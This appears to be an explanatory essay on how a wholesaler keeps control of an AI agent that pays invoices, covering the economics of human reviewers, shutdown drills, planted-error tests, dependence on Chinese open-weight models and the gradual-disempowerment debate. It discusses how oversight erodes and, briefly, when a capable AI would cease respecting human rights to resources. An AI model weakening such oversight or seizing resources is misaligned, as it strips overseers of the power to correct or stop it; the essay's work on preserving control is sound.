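Suppose the wholesaler's two reviewers cost $600 a day between them, catch 60% of the agent's errors, and save $200 with each one they catch. When the agent made 20 errors a day, they saved $2,400. An update then cuts the error rate from 1% to 0.1%, or two errors a day:

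2 × 60% × $200 = $240

The reviewers now cost $360 a day more than they save, so the firm removes them.

This calculation leaves out rare, large losses. Suppose a gang could slip its own account numbers into the supplier records and steal $1,000,000. The firm expects this once in 1,000 working days, or about four years, and the reviewers would stop it half the time:

$1,000,000 ÷ 1,000 × 50% = $500

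That raises the reviewers' value to $740 a day, and the firm should keep them.

The answer depends on how often the fraud would happen and how often the reviewers would stop it, and the firm can't easily estimate either. If the fraud is likely only once in 1,390 days, the reviewers roughly break even. If they would stop it a third of the time rather than half, they are worth $573 a day and the firm should let them go. Experience doesn't help much, because the firm has a 61% chance of seeing no such fraud in two years if the true rate is one in 1,000 days, and a 90% chance if it is one in 5,000. To be 95% confident that the rate is below the break-even point, the firm would need nearly 17 years without a fraud, and the agent would have changed many times by then.

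The firm can make the estimate matter less by capping the loss. Suppose its bank refuses to send more than $100,000 in total to accounts added in the past month. The fraud then costs at most a tenth as much, and the reviewers are worth only $290 a day. (A gang willing to wait a month could get around this cap.) Removing the reviewers might then make financial sense, but the firm would also lose the people who would take over if the agent stopped.

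### A switch the firm can't afford to use

The manager has the formal power to switch the agent off, because she can cancel its access to the bank in a minute. But she can use that power in practice only if the wholesaler can keep operating afterwards, which requires people who can do the work, records they can use, another supplier, and enough time to make the change.

Processing 2,000 invoices a day by hand, at six minutes each, would take 34 people. If the two reviewers are still there, the wholesaler needs 32 temporary clerks at $300 a day each. That comes to $9,600 a day, or $288,000 for six weeks. A manager who suspects the agent is losing $3,000 a day would lose less by leaving it on.

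Delay can make withdrawal cheaper. The wholesaler's contracts allow it 60 days to pay, so if it can install another system within four weeks, it can hold most invoices and hire a few clerks for the urgent ones. If a replacement takes six months, the first of those invoices will fall due about four months before the new system is ready. The firm has the practical power to withdraw the agent if:

time it can manage without the agent ≥ time it needs to replace it

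The records matter because the agent may have promised a supplier payment by Friday. If the only list of such promises is in an account with the software's developer, the wholesaler may lose the list when it closes the account. It could avoid this by saving a copy every week in a form that a clerk can read. The wholesaler should also ask which model a rival product uses, since both products may depend on the same one.

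### Chinese models in American companies

In 2012, a committee of the US House of Representatives warned that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Phone companies, mostly small rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another House committee recall this history in a November report on American companies' use of Chinese AI models. These models are open-weight, so anyone can download the numbers a model learned in training, adapt the model and run it on their own computers. According to the House Select Committee on China's announcement of the report, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the committees also examined whether American firms have to choose between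 expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, summarises the committees as warning that removing the Chinese models would take several years and cost billions of dollars. In their foreword, the two chairmen use those terms for foreign technology in general, but write that replacing AI models that have spread into other products "can take months of work".

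*US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026) reports that the delivery company DoorDash told investigators it might need six months to replace one Chinese model that formed part of a bigger system. In most other places where it used Chinese models, the company expected to be able to replace them almost at once. It had deployed 25 families of these models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. The number of models is therefore a poor measure of dependence, because one model with a lot of other software built around it can matter more than all the rest.

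Dependence can also be hard to see. The rental company Airbnb uses adapted Chinese models to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between its assistant and guests or hosts. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash has paid the models' developers anything, so their spending would not reveal the dependence. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its main model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only when an independent developer identified the underlying model. The chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials" that would tell buyers which models a product contains.

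Downloading a model gives a firm some protection because, as IANS notes, it can keep using its copy even if the developer changes the terms for newer versions, whereas a firm that rents a model over the internet may lose it when the supplier withdraws it. The chairmen, both Republicans, want a national effort to develop American alternatives, which gives them a reason to emphasise the danger. DoorDash's six months is also an estimate of how long a replacement would take, but that is a long time to keep using a model that a firm has decided it can't trust.

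### Losing influence without losing any one system

Even if every firm could switch off its own AI agents, people might still lose influence over the economy as a whole. Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of loss gradual disempowerment and argue that it could become permanent.

In their account, people steer the economy partly through deliberate acts such as strikes and boycotts, but mostly because firms need workers and customers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output, and about 60% of output pays for labour. If AI replaces most human work, workers receive a smaller share of output and can buy less of what firms produce, and strikes become less effective. Firms then have less reason to provide what people want, even if every AI system follows its instructions.

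People could become richer and still lose influence. Suppose an economy produces $100 billion a year, of which workers receive $60 billion. With AI, output triples to $300 billion and workers' pay rises to $75 billion. Workers earn 25% more, but their share of income has fallen from 60% to 25%, so firms have more reason to produce for other buyers.

Oversight within each firm might not reveal the change. Suppose the wholesaler's agent arranges prices and deliveries with its suppliers' agents, and reviewers at every firm check their own agent's decisions. The agents come to favour suppliers whose software answers within seconds. Each order is reasonable, but small suppliers who do business by telephone gradually disappear without any manager having chosen that outcome.

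Kulveit and colleagues also expect firms with strict oversight to lose out to those that hand more control to AI. The wholesaler's figures show how this could happen. A competitor without reviewers saves $360 a day, or $90,000 a year, until the million-dollar fraud occurs. The fraud has a 37% chance of not occurring in the first four years, by which time the competitor may have taken the careful firm's customers. The researchers therefore regard laws that require human oversight mostly as stopgaps, because the more such a law costs firms, the harder they will try to get around it.

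*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad at all, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and AI that reliably served human interests might increase their effective control. The essay also suggests that society could deal with the problems as they emerge, and offers a guess that they are ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. But dealing with problems as they emerge requires the practical power to take decisions back, and DoorDash might need half a year to do that for one model.

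Another reply is that people will still have the political power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper on liability for AI agents, makes this point and adds that governments could direct income to those who lose their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would be enough. They compare a state funded by taxes from AI to one funded by natural resources, which has less reason to listen to its citizens because it needs their taxes less.

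People could also own shares in the companies that profit from AI. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this might keep people wealthy, but expect them to have less say in economic decisions. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) presents a mathematical argument that property and contract rights protect people from a highly capable AI only while:

AI's dependence on people + cost of conflict to the AI > share of resources people need

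As an AI's dependence on people falls towards zero, only the losses it would suffer in a conflict still protect them. This argument applies to an AI that seeks resources people have, so it has little bearing on an agent that only pays bills.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues' scenario of a society sliding towards catastrophe includes feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the slide, such as organised resistance. The criticism is fair, and the European Union's Platform Work Directive is one example of such resistance succeeding. But Jedlička still expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause serious disruption. Workers also have the most power to resist while firms still need them.

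*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) offers a framework in which humanity could keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. For example, a shopkeeper who has no access to a wholesaler's AI agent can still buy from another wholesaler, if there is one.

Evidence on how people use AI now doesn't settle the dispute. Anthropic reports that independent researchers at the SALT Lab found people delegating consequential tasks in over half of conversations with Claude. In nearly three-quarters, however, people set the direction and Claude assisted. This suggests that people still direct much of their own work with AI, but it doesn't measure how much influence they have over an economy. Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that oversight in each firm is not enough to protect that influence. Their prediction that people will lose it permanently is much less certain,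 because it depends on AI replacing most human work and on governments failing to respond.

### Measures that preserve control

The wholesaler can do little about the economy as a whole, but it can preserve its power over its own agent.

**Narrow permissions** cap the largest loss and make the agent easier to replace, because clerks or another system would have fewer tasks to take over. They fail when small exceptions accumulate. If the manager raises the $5,000 payment limit by 20% every quarter because large bills keep getting stuck, it will reach about $21,500 in two years, even though nobody proposed so large an increase. Giving permissions an expiry date helps only if the manager has to justify each renewal.

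**Reversible actions** give people time to correct a mistake. If the wholesaler holds each payment for 24 hours, a reviewer who recognises a forged letter that afternoon can still stop the money. The hold is useless if the wholesaler learns of the error only when the real supplier complains a month later. The wholesaler should therefore record how long it takes to discover each wrong payment. If it discovers only 10 of 40 within a day but 30 within five days, a five-day hold on payments to new accounts would be much more useful than a 24-hour one.

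**Autonomy widened in stages** limits the harm while the firm learns how the agent behaves. Mitchell and colleagues note that nobody can list all of an agent's possible actions and failures in advance, so tests before launch can't be complete. The wholesaler's agent might at first only recommend decisions, then pay matching invoices up to $500, and later up to $5,000. Before each step, the manager could require evidence from random checks. If *p* is the highest error rate she will accept, the number of invoices that must pass without an error, for 95% confidence, is roughly:

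3 ÷ *p*

For an error rate of 0.1%, that is 3,000 invoices. If reviewers recognise only 60% of errors, they need to check 5,000, which would take about 14 weeks at 73 a day. But success with small invoices is weak evidence about large ones, which fraudsters have more reason to forge. An update can also make the earlier results irrelevant. Firms should therefore move the agent back a stage after a major update or a bad week, though they may be tempted to move it only forward.

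**Authority to stop without penalty** makes people more likely to use the switch. A reviewer who suspects fraud can't be certain, so some of her stops will be needless. If her manager counts those against her, she will probably wait for proof, and by then the money may be gone. The authority also fails if the only person who has it is on holiday, or if a sales manager can restart the agent before anyone has investigated. The wholesaler could let either reviewer stop payments and require someone outside the sales and payments departments to approve the restart.

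Planted errors measure whether reviewers still notice mistakes. They also give reviewers practice when real errors have become rare. If an agent makes two errors a day, planting two more doubles the number reviewers could find. If they catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their measured hit rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. With 200 planted errors, the margin falls to about 7 points. The test fails if reviewers learn to recognise the fakes, or if the firm plants only old kinds of fraud while real fraudsters invent new ones. The payment program must block every planted invoice so that the firm doesn't lose money when reviewers miss one.

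**Shutdown drills** test whether the firm can withdraw the agent in practice. Once a quarter, the manager could switch the agent off for a day without warning. This is a harder test than practising on old invoices, because the open disputes and urgent bills are real. Most of the day's invoices can wait, so the drill should cause little disruption. But one quiet day can't show how the firm would cope with a month's backlog, so the manager should sometimes extend the drill to several days and include the end of a month, when more bills fall due. The drill can also mislead if staff get through it with another AI product that runs on the same model.

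**Refusing a use** is the remaining option if nobody could oversee it. Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight may sometimes be humanly impossible and leave open what should happen then. Suppose the developer offers to let the agent sign three-year supply contracts on its own. The wholesaler might not learn for two years that a contract was bad, and couldn't cancel it then. It should refuse unless it can limit the possible loss to an amount it could bear. But refusing could also leave the wholesaler worse off, because clerks may sign worse contracts than the agent would. A ban may also fail in practice if staff let the agent draft every contract and then sign without reading.

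### Signs that control is slipping

A falling error rate can hide a loss of control. The wholesaler's figures might change like this over two years:

| Measurement | At launch | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's error rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Share of money paid without a person's decision | 40% | 95% |
| Limit on one payment | $5,000 | $21,500 |
| Planted errors caught | 60% | 35% |
| Time from a reviewer's alarm to a stop | 10 minutes | 3 hours |
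| Staff who processed invoices unaided in the past quarter | 6 | 1 |
| Time the firm can manage without the agent | 40 working days | 5 working days |
| Time needed to replace the agent | 20 working days | 120 working days |

A manager who looked only at the error rate would think all was well. The share of money paid without a person's decision is a company-level version of a measure Kulveit and colleagues suggest for the whole economy, the scale of unsupervised AI spending. A rise in this share is not necessarily bad, since the firm bought the agent to save people's time. It is more worrying when reviewers also catch fewer planted errors and take longer to stop the agent.

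The last two rows matter most. At launch, the wholesaler could manage without the agent for twice as long as it would take to replace it. Two years later, it could manage for only five days, while a replacement would take 120. The manager could set a rule at launch that the agent gets no wider permissions once replacing it would take longer than the firm can manage without it. Someone whose bonus doesn't depend on clearing invoices should check the figures, because the manager will be under most pressure to relax the rule when the agent is performing well.
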